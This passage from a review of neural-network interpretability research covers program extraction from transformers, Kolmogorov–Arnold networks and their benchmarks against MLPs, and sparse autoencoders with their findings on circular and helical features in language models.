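The networks in MIPS were tiny, and language models use transformers. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues have since extracted programs from small transformers (*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, 2026). They first translate the whole network into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer, and then delete every part whose removal hardly changes the answers. For one network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the translation had 16,201,616 lines and the pruned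 program had three. Finding the most frequent character is close to the majority task on which MIPS failed.

Extraction worked mainly for networks that had learned a general method. Huang and colleagues trained their transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The networks handled the longer inputs on eight algorithmic tasks, and extraction produced a program for each. It failed on the three tasks where the networks didn't generalise. With a set of simple artificial languages, extraction succeeded for 9 of the 14 networks that generalised and none of the three that didn't. This is a problem for using extraction as a safety check, because it may fail on the networks that most need checking, although the failure could itself serve as a warning. The researchers also counted a program as faithful if it agreed with the network on 90% of inputs, which is far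 below what a proof about the network would need.

So far, researchers have turned only parts of full-sized language models into programs. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier words it draws on. They gave a language model examples of each head's attention pattern and asked it to write Python that would predict the pattern. They scored each program by dividing the overlap between the predicted and real patterns by their combined extent. If a head gives two words weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the score is 0.8/1.2, or 67%.

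The best available programs averaged 69% for GPT-2, 74% for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 79% for one with 3 billion, though an appendix gives lower averages for the first two, 61% and 67%. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs made the models worse at predicting text, by as little as 16% on the usual measure. Part of that resilience comes from heads that hardly matter, since in the 1.1-billion-parameter model, deleting the same heads did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. Many of the successful programs are simple, such as one that puts most of a head's attention on the first word. These programs predict only which words a head attends to, and leave the rest of the network, including its store of facts, unchanged.

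Other researchers have made the problem easier by changing the network or weakening the guarantee. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable programs from a "Discrete Transformer" designed for the purpose. *BlockCert* (2025) works on ordinary pre-trained transformers and gives each extracted block a certificate that a small program can check. The certificate records how closely the replacement matches the original on a particular set of data, not on all inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), methods that prove things about a network's mechanisms still work only on small models.

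### Does a smarter network export more?

Tegmark has suggested a reason why extraction may get easier. In a November 2025 talk, he said that cats can't code, whereas people can write down a modest fraction of what they know in Python. He conjectures that this fraction grows with a network's intelligence. If so, a system close to superintelligence would be very good at turning its own knowledge into verified code, which people could trust and use in its place.

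The best evidence for the conjecture is that language models have become much better at writing programs, including programs with proofs. The rising scores from Hayes and colleagues are weaker evidence, because they come from three models of different designs and measure how well an outside model can describe attention patterns, not how much of its own knowledge a model can write down.

Tegmark's conjecture is about the share of its knowledge that a network can export as code, so a growing amount of exported code wouldn't establish it. Suppose that one network has 100 units of knowledge and can export 10, while a more intelligent one has 1,000 and can export 50. The second exports five times as much, but its share is 5% rather than 10%. Nobody has proposed a way of counting such units. People are also a less encouraging precedent than Tegmark suggests, since an expert programmer can't write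 down how they recognise a friend's face any better than a child can. Huang and colleagues think whole language models are unlikely to reduce to simple programs, because their training data are so varied, but find it plausible that such models contain small programs for particular tasks. Mayer complained in 2023 that extraction lagged far behind what models could do, and later work on transformers hasn't closed that gap.

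### From reading the algorithm to asking for it

In his 2023 talk, Tegmark had presented extraction as a fallback for when an AI wasn't capable enough to write a program and its proof directly. People could then train a black box on the task and have an "AI neuroscientist" recover the algorithm from it. MIPS was a prototype of this fallback. Over the next two years, language models improved enough to make writing the program and proof directly practical for many small programs, and the group moved to vericoding.

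In 2025 Tegmark still spoke of extracting a network's knowledge, although the method had changed. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, he said, nobody would put Bengio on board to steer; they would ask him to code it and then verify the code. In the abstract of a September 2026 talk, *Neural network interpretability*, Tegmark (2026) calls the goal "self-export" and describes it as the ultimate challenge for interpretability. A model that exports its own knowledge writes down the algorithm itself, so nobody needs to look inside the network and read it from the hidden states, as MIPS did.

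One clear advantage of asking for a program is that it isn't limited to what training on examples can find. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 set the weights of small networks directly from plain-language descriptions. They proved that 25 of its first attempts at 30 new tasks were exactly right on every valid input. They also proved that for checksums like the one on payment cards, ordinary training gets almost no signal about which rule to learn, and their training runs were consistent with this. MIPS could not have recovered such a rule, because the network would not have learned it. They add that when someone needs only the rule, an ordinary program is simpler than a network. Tan gives another reason to focus on generation: people already deploy AI-written code faster than anyone can review it, and machine-checked proof is one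 of the few safeguards that could keep pace.

But the two routes do different jobs. Someone using a language model must supply a specification, whereas MIPS needed only examples and could in principle have found an algorithm that no human had thought of. A network trained to forecast the weather can't explain its method in words, so its knowledge would still have to be extracted from its weights and activations. And a verified program written by a language model doesn't show whether the model itself is trustworthy, and finding that out was the first of the group's three reasons for looking inside networks.

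## 2023–2025: Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

MIPS is meant to recover the algorithm that a trained network uses. The MIT group has also tried to build networks that are easier to interpret from the start. Its best-known design is the Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which replaces the weights of an ordinary network with learned curves. An earlier attempt kept the ordinary architecture and changed only the training.

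### Charging for long connections

Connecting distant brain cells takes energy and space, and brains are highly modular. Artificial networks have no such cost. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, therefore gave every node a position in a plane and made long connections expensive. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, minimises

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{connections}} d\,|w|,$$

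where $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the usual loss, $d$ is the length of a connection and $w$ its weight. (A similar term covers the constants.) A weight of 2 between nodes 3 units apart adds 6 to the sum. Training can reduce this by shrinking the weight, but it can also get stuck with a few long connections that it needs. Every 200 steps or so, the program therefore tries swapping important nodes with others in the same layer. If a swap brings those two nodes to within 1 unit, the cost falls from 6 to 2 and the network's output stays the same.

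The structure is often visible in a drawing of the trained network. A network trained to compute $x_2^2+\sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1+x_3)^3$ split into two separate strands, one for each formula. Another learned addition modulo 59, the task from "The Clock and the Pizza", and formed three clusters. Two arranged the numbers in circles and the third in a three-dimensional bow tie. Removing any one cluster cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%.

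Liu and colleagues describe the loss of performance as modest at most. That is fair for handwritten digits, where accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, but the error on one formula rose more than tenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013. The drawings show only which parts of a network work together, so someone still has to interpret the weights to find out what those parts compute.

### A theorem that seemed useless

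KANs take their name from a result that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. Any continuous function of $n$ variables on a bounded region can be written as

$$f=g_1(s_1)+g_2(s_2)+\dots+g_{2n+1}(s_{2n+1}),\qquad s_j=h_{j,1}(x_1)+\dots+h_{j,n}(x_n),$$

where every inner function $h_{j,i}$ and every outer function $g_j$ is a continuous function of a single variable. A function of two variables needs ten inner functions and five outer ones. The only operation that ever combines different variables is addition. Multiplication of positive numbers, for instance, becomes $xy=\exp(\log x+\log y)$.

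Fifteen functions of one variable can be plotted as fifteen curves, which would make a network built from them readable. But the theorem guarantees only that the curves are continuous. They can be jagged at every scale, even fractal, and a network could not learn such curves from any realistic amount of data. Girosi and Poggio called a 1989 paper "Kolmogorov's theorem is irrelevant". Kůrková replied with "Kolmogorov's theorem is relevant", but machine learning researchers mostly came to regard the theorem as "theoretically sound but practically useless", as Liu, Wang and colleagues put it in *KAN* (2024).

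Liu, Tegmark and their colleagues were more optimistic because the functions people meet in science are usually smooth and made of simpler parts, so the worst case may rarely matter. This reasoning goes back to Tegmark's 2016 paper with Lin and Rolnick. They also dropped the theorem's fixed shape of two layers with $2n+1$ nodes in the middle, so a KAN can have any number of layers of any width. Some functions need the extra depth. For example, $\exp(\sin(x_1^2+x_2^2)+\sin(x_3^2+x_4^2))$ takes three layers of smooth curves, one for the squares, one for the sines and one for the exponential, and may have no smooth two-layer version.

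### Curves on the edges

In a KAN, each connection (or edge) applies its own learned curve instead of a weight, and the nodes only add, without the fixed function of an MLP:

$$x_{l+1,j}=\sum_i \phi_{l,j,i}(x_{l,i}).$$

Here $x_{l,i}$ is the value at node $i$ of layer $l$. Each curve is mostly a spline, a chain of cubic pieces that join smoothly at the points of a grid. The spline is a sum of small bumps, $\sum_i c_iB_i(x)$, and the network learns the height $c_i$ of each. A bump covers only four neighbouring intervals, so adjusting its height changes the curve only there. A spline on $G$ intervals has $G+3$ heights, so a KAN has many more parameters than an MLP with the same connections and must therefore use fewer nodes.

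Multiplication shows what such a network looks like. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN on examples of $xy$, and it settled on two hidden nodes, A and B, with these curves:

| Edge | Learned curve, up to scaling |
|---|---|
| $x$ to A, $y$ to A | straight lines |
| $x$ to B, $y$ to B | squares |
| A to output | $s^2/2$ |
| B to output | $-s/2$ |

Node A holds $x+y$ and node B holds $x^2+y^2$, so the output is

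$$\tfrac12(x+y)^2-\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)=xy.$$

For inputs 3 and 5, A is 3 + 5 = 8 and B is 3² + 5² = 34, so the output is 8²/2 − 34/2 = 32 − 17 = 15. The four-node MLP circuit from 2016 also used squares to multiply two numbers, but its output was only approximately right.

### Pruning the network and naming its curves

A user who doesn't know the formula can't know how many nodes it needs. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with too many and adding two penalties during training. One is the average size of each curve's output. The other is an entropy term,

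$$S=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is a curve's share of the total size in its layer. Two curves of size 1 and 1 have the same total as two of size 1.9 and 0.1, so the size penalty treats them alike. Their entropies are 0.69 and 0.20, and the second penalty therefore pushes the network to concentrate its work in a few curves. After training, the program deletes any node whose largest incoming or outgoing curve is smaller than 0.01.

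The user then tries to recognise the remaining curves, and can ask the program for suggestions. For each guess $g$, the program finds the values of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ that make $c\,g(ax+b)+d$ fit the curve best, replaces the curve with that function and trains those values further. In the paper's demonstration, the data came from $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ and the network started with five hidden nodes, four of which turned out to be unnecessary. The three remaining curves looked like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. Once the program had swapped in those functions and trained further, the error dropped to the limit of the computer's arithmetic, and the program printed $1.0e^{1.0y^2+1.0\sin(3.14x)}$.

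AI Feynman could also have found this formula. Liu and colleagues argue that symbolic regression usually returns either the right answer or nothing useful, whereas a user can inspect a half-finished KAN and correct it. A KAN can also fit functions that have no short formula, such as the Bessel functions used in physics.

One network even found a shorter route than the researchers had. For Einstein's rule for adding velocities, $(u+v)/(1+uv)$ with the speed of light set to 1, they had worked out a KAN with five layers. Training found one with two, because

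$$\frac{u+v}{1+uv}=\tanh(\operatorname{artanh}u+\operatorname{artanh}v).$$

Combining two speeds of 0.5, in units of the speed of light, gives 0.8 whether one uses the relativistic formula $(u+v)/(1+uv)$ or adds $\operatorname{artanh}u$ and $\operatorname{artanh}v$ and takes the tanh of the sum. Physicists call $\operatorname{artanh}u$ the rapidity, and a student who had never heard of it could in principle have discovered it from the curves the network learned.

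### The accuracy claims

Liu and colleagues also proved that a KAN's error can shrink as $G^{-4}$, where $G$ is the number of grid intervals, so doubling $G$ cuts the error 16-fold. This rate holds for any number of inputs, provided the function can be represented with smooth curves. An older theory gives an exponent of $4/d$ for $d$ inputs, so with 100 inputs, doubling the number of parameters cuts the error by less than 3%. The proof does not determine the constant that multiplies $G^{-4}$, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge depends on the number of inputs.

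They tested the claim on five functions known to have smooth representations, one of them with 100 inputs. KANs came close to the predicted rate, while MLPs improved slowly and soon levelled off. On one two-input function that they examined more closely, the error fell only roughly as $G^{-3}$, because a few points, probably near the edges of the region, had much larger errors than the rest. Finer grids also stop helping once the network has too many parameters for its data. With 1,000 training examples and $15G$ parameters, one KAN did best on new data at about 50 intervals.

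The best KAN was more accurate than the best MLP on all 15 special functions tested from mathematics and physics. The two did about equally well on 27 of the Feynman equations. KANs did much better on Poisson's equation, where a KAN with two layers of width 10 had an error of $10^{-7}$, compared with $10^{-5}$ for an MLP with about 100 times as many parameters. Liu and colleagues warn that this comparison may have been unfair to the MLP, because the true solution was the kind of formula KANs are good at. They also caution that their KANs typically took ten times as long to train as MLPs.

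### Knots and trapped electrons

To show that KANs could help scientists, Liu and colleagues took up a problem that Google DeepMind had studied with mathematicians: predicting a knot's signature, a whole number calculated by algebra, from 17 other properties of the knot. DeepMind's MLP was right 78.0% of the time with about 300,000 parameters, while a KAN with about 200 parameters was right 81.6% of the time.

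Most of that difference in size had little to do with KANs. Soon after the paper came out, a lab at Georgia Tech found that an MLP with 60 parameters reached 80% accuracy. Liu and colleagues report this finding alongside their own result.

The formulas are more interesting. DeepMind's mathematicians had used their network's hints to find that the signature closely follows a simple ratio of three geometric measurements, $\lambda$, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_i$. KANs given the same three measurements produced a range of formulas:

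| Source of the formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mathematicians: $\lambda\mu_r/(\mu_r^2+\mu_i^2)$ | 83.1% |
| KAN with one layer | 62.6% |
| KAN with two layers and one hidden node | 71.9% |
| KAN with two layers and two hidden nodes | 84.0% |
| The same KAN, fitted to a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% |

The 84.0% formula is slightly better than the human one but takes several lines and mixes sines, tangents and nested exponentials. The last formula, after dividing top and bottom by 4.76, is about $\lambda\mu_r/(1.27\mu_r^2+0.74\mu_i^2+0.65\mu_i)$. It resembles the mathematicians' ratio, but only because the researchers told the program to look for a ratio. They then trained 200 small KANs to find any relation among the 18 properties, without naming a target. The networks found three relations, all already known and one true by definition, and Liu and colleagues wrote that they had "not discovered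 anything new yet".

In physics, Liu and colleagues studied materials in which electrons either spread out or become trapped, and tried to recover the formula for the boundary between the two. For one model the correct boundary is $\alpha E+2\lambda-2=0$, where $E$ is the electron's energy and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ describe the material. The automatic method returned an expression with seven terms that classified 99.0% of cases correctly. Rescaled to give $\lambda$ a coefficient of 2, it becomes $0.93\alpha E+2\lambda-2.41$ plus four small terms. Liu and colleagues suggest that a user could delete the small terms and round the rest. Someone who knows the correct formula can recognize it in this expression, but rounding 2.41 to 2 is hard to justify without knowing it.

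### KAN 2.0

*KAN 2.0* (August 2024) acknowledges that the squares in the multiplication network are "far from obvious" to a person looking at it. The new version adds nodes that multiply, so a network trained on $xy$ multiplies $x$ by $y$ directly. It also has a compiler that turns a known formula into a KAN, which the user can train on data to find what the formula leaves out. The compiler converted all 120 Feynman equations. A third tool tests which inputs belong together, much as AI Feynman 2.0 did, and draws the result as a tree. It also works on MLPs, and in two simple examples it recovered the right tree from both a KAN and an MLP.

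In one of the demonstrations that went less smoothly, the researchers looked for a change of coordinates that makes the space around a black hole flat. An MLP reduced the error to $10^{-8}$, but the KAN got stuck at $10^{-3}$ because it had learned the correct solution on one side of a point and its negative on the other. About one in three random starts avoided this problem. The researchers got the best result by training a KAN on the MLP's solution and then refining it, which reduced the error to $10^{-15}$.

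In another experiment, the researchers tried to recover the law for the stress in a stretched material. A KAN that started from the textbook approximation for small stretches was left with an error of 0.007, whereas one that started from random curves found the exact law. Choosing a formula for each learned curve also took judgement. For the energy of a fast-moving particle, $x^{1/2}$ fitted a learned curve slightly better than the correct $x^{-1/2}$, so the researchers had to choose between them using the physical requirement that the energy should become infinite as the particle approaches the speed of light.

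### Fairer comparisons

A KAN has many more parameters than an MLP of the same shape and needs much more arithmetic. *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) gives formulas for both quantities. By these formulas, a KAN layer joining 10 nodes to 10 others, with cubic splines on five intervals, has 1,110 parameters and the equivalent MLP layer has 110. The KAN layer also needs about 130 times as much arithmetic. The paper then compares networks matched either in parameters or in arithmetic.

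MLPs did better on six of eight general datasets, all eight image datasets and both audio datasets, and slightly better on text. KANs kept their advantage on formulas from the original paper, winning on seven of eight when both networks had the same number of parameters. With equal computation, that advantage mostly disappeared: KANs won on two formulas, lost on one and were about level with MLPs on the rest.

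Yu and colleagues then replaced the MLP's usual fixed functions with splines, and the MLP matched or beat the KAN on every formula. This suggests that the KAN's advantage came from the splines and had little to do with the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *kan kolmogorov arnold networks* had similarly complained that the theorem is "basically unused" and that the name should refer to splines. Liu and colleagues had themselves written that KANs are "nothing more than combinations of splines and MLPs".

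Liu and colleagues had also suggested in the original paper that KANs forget less than MLPs. They taught a KAN a curve with five peaks, one peak at a time, and it kept the earlier peaks because each of its bumps affects only a small range of inputs. They warned that this example was extremely simple and might not carry over to data with many inputs. Yu and colleagues tried the same approach with handwritten digits, teaching the networks 0 to 2, then 3 to 5, then 6 to 9. After the last group, the KANs got none of the first two groups right, while an MLP with 400,000 parameters still recognised 74% of the first and 65% of the second.

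These tests are limited because the KANs in the classification tasks had at most 16 nodes in a hidden layer, compared with up to 1,024 for the MLPs, and both kinds of network trained briefly. Tuning can also matter as much as the design. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) used both kinds of network to find the lowest energy of skyrmions, stable twisted patterns in a physical field. The KAN reached an energy 0.0009 lower than an MLP with default settings did, but within 0.0001 of a well-tuned MLP's. Which of the two was ahead depended on whether training was measured in rounds or seconds. The paper still recommends KANs as the safer default for this problem.

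### Replies, and the doubt about smooth curves

Liu and colleagues anticipated criticism of KANs' speed, saying that they had not tried hard to make KANs efficient and regarded slow training as an engineering problem. *KAN 2.0* partly supports this view. One training run that had taken a day on an ordinary processor took 20 seconds after the improvements, and less than a second on a graphics processor, but KANs remained slower than MLPs, especially at large sizes.

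Liu responded to the complaint that KANs are only MLPs in disguise in *Philosophical thoughts on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, arguing that two designs can express the same functions and still differ in how well they train and generalise and how easy they are to interpret. Later work supports the claim that the two can express the same functions. In *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks*, Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos show how to convert a KAN whose curves consist of straight pieces into a ReLU network, which replaces negative values with zero, and back again. The claims made for KANs also shifted somewhat. The 2024 abstract of *KAN* presented them as rivals to MLPs in both accuracy and interpretability, whereas the abstract of the version published at the ICLR conference (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) opened with the difficulty of getting interpretable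 knowledge out of black boxes.

It is harder to settle whether suitable curves exist, because the $G^{-4}$ result assumes smooth curves and the theorem doesn't guarantee them. The revised version of *P1-KAN* (2024) cites a proof that some very well-behaved functions of several variables can't be written exactly as this kind of sum with smooth functions of fewer variables. It also cites a construction by Song, Toscano and Wang in which the curves are smooth but the sum is only approximate. An approximation is enough for a neural network, but it might take a great many curves, and extra layers may or may not help. Liu and colleagues leave open whether smooth representations exist for tasks like language, and whether training would find them if they do.

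KANs are also less effective on functions with noise, according to a 2025 paper by Shen, Zeng and colleagues that *P1-KAN* cites. Imperfect training alone can lead a user to identify a curve as the wrong function, as the mix-up between $x^{1/2}$ and $x^{-1/2}$ shows.

### Where people use them

KANs are used mainly in science and engineering, where datasets are small and people want to see how each input affects the result. *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reviews applications that include forecasting satellite traffic, modelling how sand deforms and predicting the properties of battery electrolytes. *LabelKAN* (2026) applies KANs to bird communities, where the models train more slowly but are smaller and easier to read. Liu has since started his own group at Tsinghua University, the Liu Ziming AI Science Research Group, which lists both KANs and brain-inspired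 modular training among its main publications.

Comparisons between KANs and MLPs still give mixed results. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), KANs were more accurate than MLPs on 9 of 12 classification datasets. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) found MLPs slightly but consistently better, although the best KAN was much smaller and, unusually for a KAN, faster to train.

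Some researchers have begun to verify KANs. A curve with one input is easy to bound, and a program can add these bounds layer by layer. In the multiplication network, if $x$ and $y$ lie between 0 and 1, then A and B both lie between 0 and 2. The curve from A contributes between 0 and 2, and the curve from B between −1 and 0, which proves that the output lies between −1 and 2. The true range is narrower, from 0 to 1, because A and B depend on the same inputs, which this calculation does not take into account. The gap between the proven and true ranges can grow with every layer. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) works on better approximations made of straight pieces, and cites other work on training KANs that are easier to verify.

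None of this has yet helped anyone interpret or verify a large language model. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), nobody has convincingly demonstrated KANs at that scale, and they still take more resources to train than MLPs. The nearest attempt is *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026), which replaced the MLP layers in small transformers with KANs. The researchers could measure every curve in the model instead of a few examples, and found that the curves were smooth and shared a simple structure. They conclude that KANs are useful instruments for interpretability.

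Someone could measure every curve in a KAN and still not understand the model. A KAN layer joining 8,192 nodes to 8,192 others, the width of the largest Llama 2 model, would have 67 million curves, and looking at one per second nonstop would take two years. *KAN 2.0* acknowledges that even if each curve makes sense by itself, their combined effect becomes hard to follow as the network grows, so a KAN may be readable only while it is fairly small. A new design also doesn't make the ordinary MLP layers in existing language models any easier to read.

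## 2024–2025: Sparse autoencoders and the limits of reading features

A linear probe finds one property at a time, and only if researchers already have labelled examples of it. To read a language model completely, researchers would need a list of everything it represents, including properties that nobody thought to look for. The sparse autoencoder has been the most popular tool for making such a list since 2023. The MIT group used it to find new kinds of features and studied what it misses. In 2025 several of the group's members helped run one of the most thorough tests of whether it is useful, and the results were mostly negative.

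### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A layer of a language model has a few thousand activations but seems to represent far more features. It could do this by giving each feature its own direction and adding up the directions of the features present in the current text. The features would then share activations, so a single activation would mean little by itself.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list $f$, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

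$$f=\sigma\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat x=W_df+b_d .$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $f$ to zero. Researchers call these entries latents, and each has its own direction, a column of $W_d$. Training minimises

$$L=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\times(\text{number of latents that are not zero}).$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing $x$, and the second adds a fixed penalty for each active latent. The number of active latents doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so training programs use a smoother penalty or keep only the $k$ largest latents. Researchers then label each latent based on the text that activates it, usually by having a language model write the label.

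Suppose a layer has only two activations and represents four features. French text adds a positive multiple of (1, 0), computer code of (−1, 0), sport of (0, 1) and law of (0, −1). A French article about sport might produce (3, 2). An encoder that takes the dot product of (3, 2) with each of the four directions gets 3, −3, 2 and −2. After it replaces the negatives with zero, only "French" and "sport" remain, and the decoder rebuilds 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2).

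Four diagonal directions, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), could rebuild every point just as accurately. But a French text on no particular topic produces (3, 0), which takes one latent with the original directions and two with the diagonals, each at 1.5. With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss is 0.1 for the original directions and 0.2 for the diagonals. The reconstruction error is zero either way, so only the sparsity penalty favours the meaningful directions.

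The method fails when opposing features occur together. French and code at equal strength add up to (0, 0), and no autoencoder can recover them from that. The method therefore depends on most features being absent most of the time. It also assumes that each feature is a single direction whose strength varies from text to text.

### Weekdays in a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that a single direction can't represent. They call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if it can't be split into features that vary independently or into features that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be split the first way, and "breed of dog" the second. Position on a circle is irreducible, because the horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible values for the vertical one.

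Engels and colleagues used autoencoders to search for such features. The sparsity penalty favours covering a circle with many latents, each active on a short arc, rather than with two that would both be active almost all the time. Neighbouring latents have similar directions, so they grouped latents by direction and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the right order. Days and months did the same in Mistral 7B, a larger model. The three GPT-2 groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a measure of irreducibility. Few other groups were as easy to interpret, and the researchers could not tell whether such features are rare or the method had missed them.

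To test whether models use the circles, they then asked questions like "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions, and Mistral correctly answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 10 and 8 right, about what guessing would give.

Engels and colleagues tested whether language models use a circle of the seven days to answer questions such as which day is two days after Monday. They moved the model's point for Monday to Thursday's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activations at that word with their average over all the questions. If the model uses the circle, its answer should shift from Wednesday towards Saturday. In early layers of Llama and Mistral, the change worked almost as well as copying in all the activations from a question about Thursday.

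Mistral also placed "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found otherwise in Llama 3.1. Clock times moved a weekday's point by at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the point halfway to the next day changed the time the model predicted for a train by about a minute, while an equally large push in another direction changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, with nothing meaningful between them.

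The arrangement may come from patterns in text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them, and prove that this symmetry produces such geometric structures in simple word vectors. As with the map in Llama 2, finding a striking structure in a model is weak evidence of how the model uses it.

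### A helix for addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied what models do with numbers in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 3.1 98.0%. In each model, they could approximate the activations for a number $a$ by a weighted combination of nine quantities: $a$ itself, and

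$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ and }\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100 .$$

A line combined with one circle makes a helix, like a spring, so they call this shape with four circles a generalised helix. They propose that the models add by rotation, as in the Clock method, on all four circles. For 37 + 25 the angles would be:

| Period $T$ | Angle for 37 | Angle for 25 | Total | Angle for 62 |
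|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360°, or 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 144° |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432°, or 72° | 72° |
| 100 | 133.2° | 90° | 223.2° | 223.2° |

The last circle alone would identify the answer, but 62 and 63 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a little noise could make the model mistake one for the other. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use several circles for accuracy, much as people use decimal digits instead of a slide rule.

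To test the helix fit, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and inserted activations for the right one. Real activations raised the right answer's score by 8.34, activations rebuilt from the helix's nine quantities raised it by 7.21, and those rebuilt from a standard nine-number summary that assumes no particular shape raised it by 6.13. But the standard summary beat the helix on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably store something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

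The researchers also traced the steps inside GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 combine the two numbers' helices, the step that performs the addition.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, linked this result to the calendar questions by asking Llama 3.1 which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months as a circle but doesn't find the answer by moving around it. It adds 8 and 6 to get 14, using features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then converts 14 to February. The 2024 experiment is compatible with this, because moving a point on the circle changes the starting month whatever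 arithmetic follows. But Engels and colleagues had also called the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, and that now looks wrong, at least for Llama 3.1.

### What autoencoders leave out

An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined this error in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1. They found that a linear formula applied to the original activations could predict 70–95% of the variation in the error's size, and between 15% and 72% of the error itself, depending on the autoencoder. This would be unexpected if the error were random or consisted of rare features that a larger autoencoder would find. Large autoencoders also mostly had high errors on the same words as small ones.

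They called what the formula couldn't predict the nonlinear error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew, as long as the number of active latents was fixed. In some other layers it shrank a little. A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were harder to interpret. That suggests the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered directions than the predictable part. Putting the nonlinear error back improved the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so it isn't harmless noise.

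If the trend continues, no autoencoder of this type, however large, will account for everything. Engels and colleagues concluded that there was room to make autoencoders "better, not just bigger".

*The Geometry of Concepts*, by Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), examines how the latents' directions are arranged. Li worked at the Beneficial AI Foundation and the other researchers at MIT, among them David Baek, a joint first author. They looked for parallelograms like the well-known one in which "king" differs from "queen" as "man" differs from "woman". Their first search found mostly noise, partly because of word length, which separates "Switzerland" from "Austria" but is unrelated to meaning. Once they removed such distractions, pairs of countries and capitals lined up much better. However, they demonstrated this on the model's own activations, using word pairs whose relations they already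 knew, so the method does not discover new relations among latents.

Li and colleagues' result about larger groups is firmer. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 and grouped latents that tended to be active in the same passages. Latents in the same group also had similar directions, far more than chance would explain, and one group specialised in code and mathematics. They compare these groups to lobes of a brain and ask whether single latents are the right unit of study, but they don't explain why the structure forms.

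### 113 datasets and a negative result

None of this shows that autoencoders find the features a model really uses, because nobody has a list of those features to compare against. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on a practical task, training probes. If latents correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need less data and be more robust than one that uses raw activations. Tegmark advised the team, but the senior researcher was Neel Nanda, and they did the work in his stream of the MATS training programme.

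They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether an address is in Manhattan and whether one sentence follows from another. For each dataset, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five methods that used the raw activations of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model: logistic regression, regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small MLP. They repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1.

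Kantamneni and colleagues imagined two practitioners, one who could choose only from the five standard methods and one who could also choose autoencoder probes. Each picked a method using separate validation data and only then learned its test score, because reporting the best test score would favour whoever had more methods to try, by chance alone. With plenty of balanced data, the second practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average than the first.

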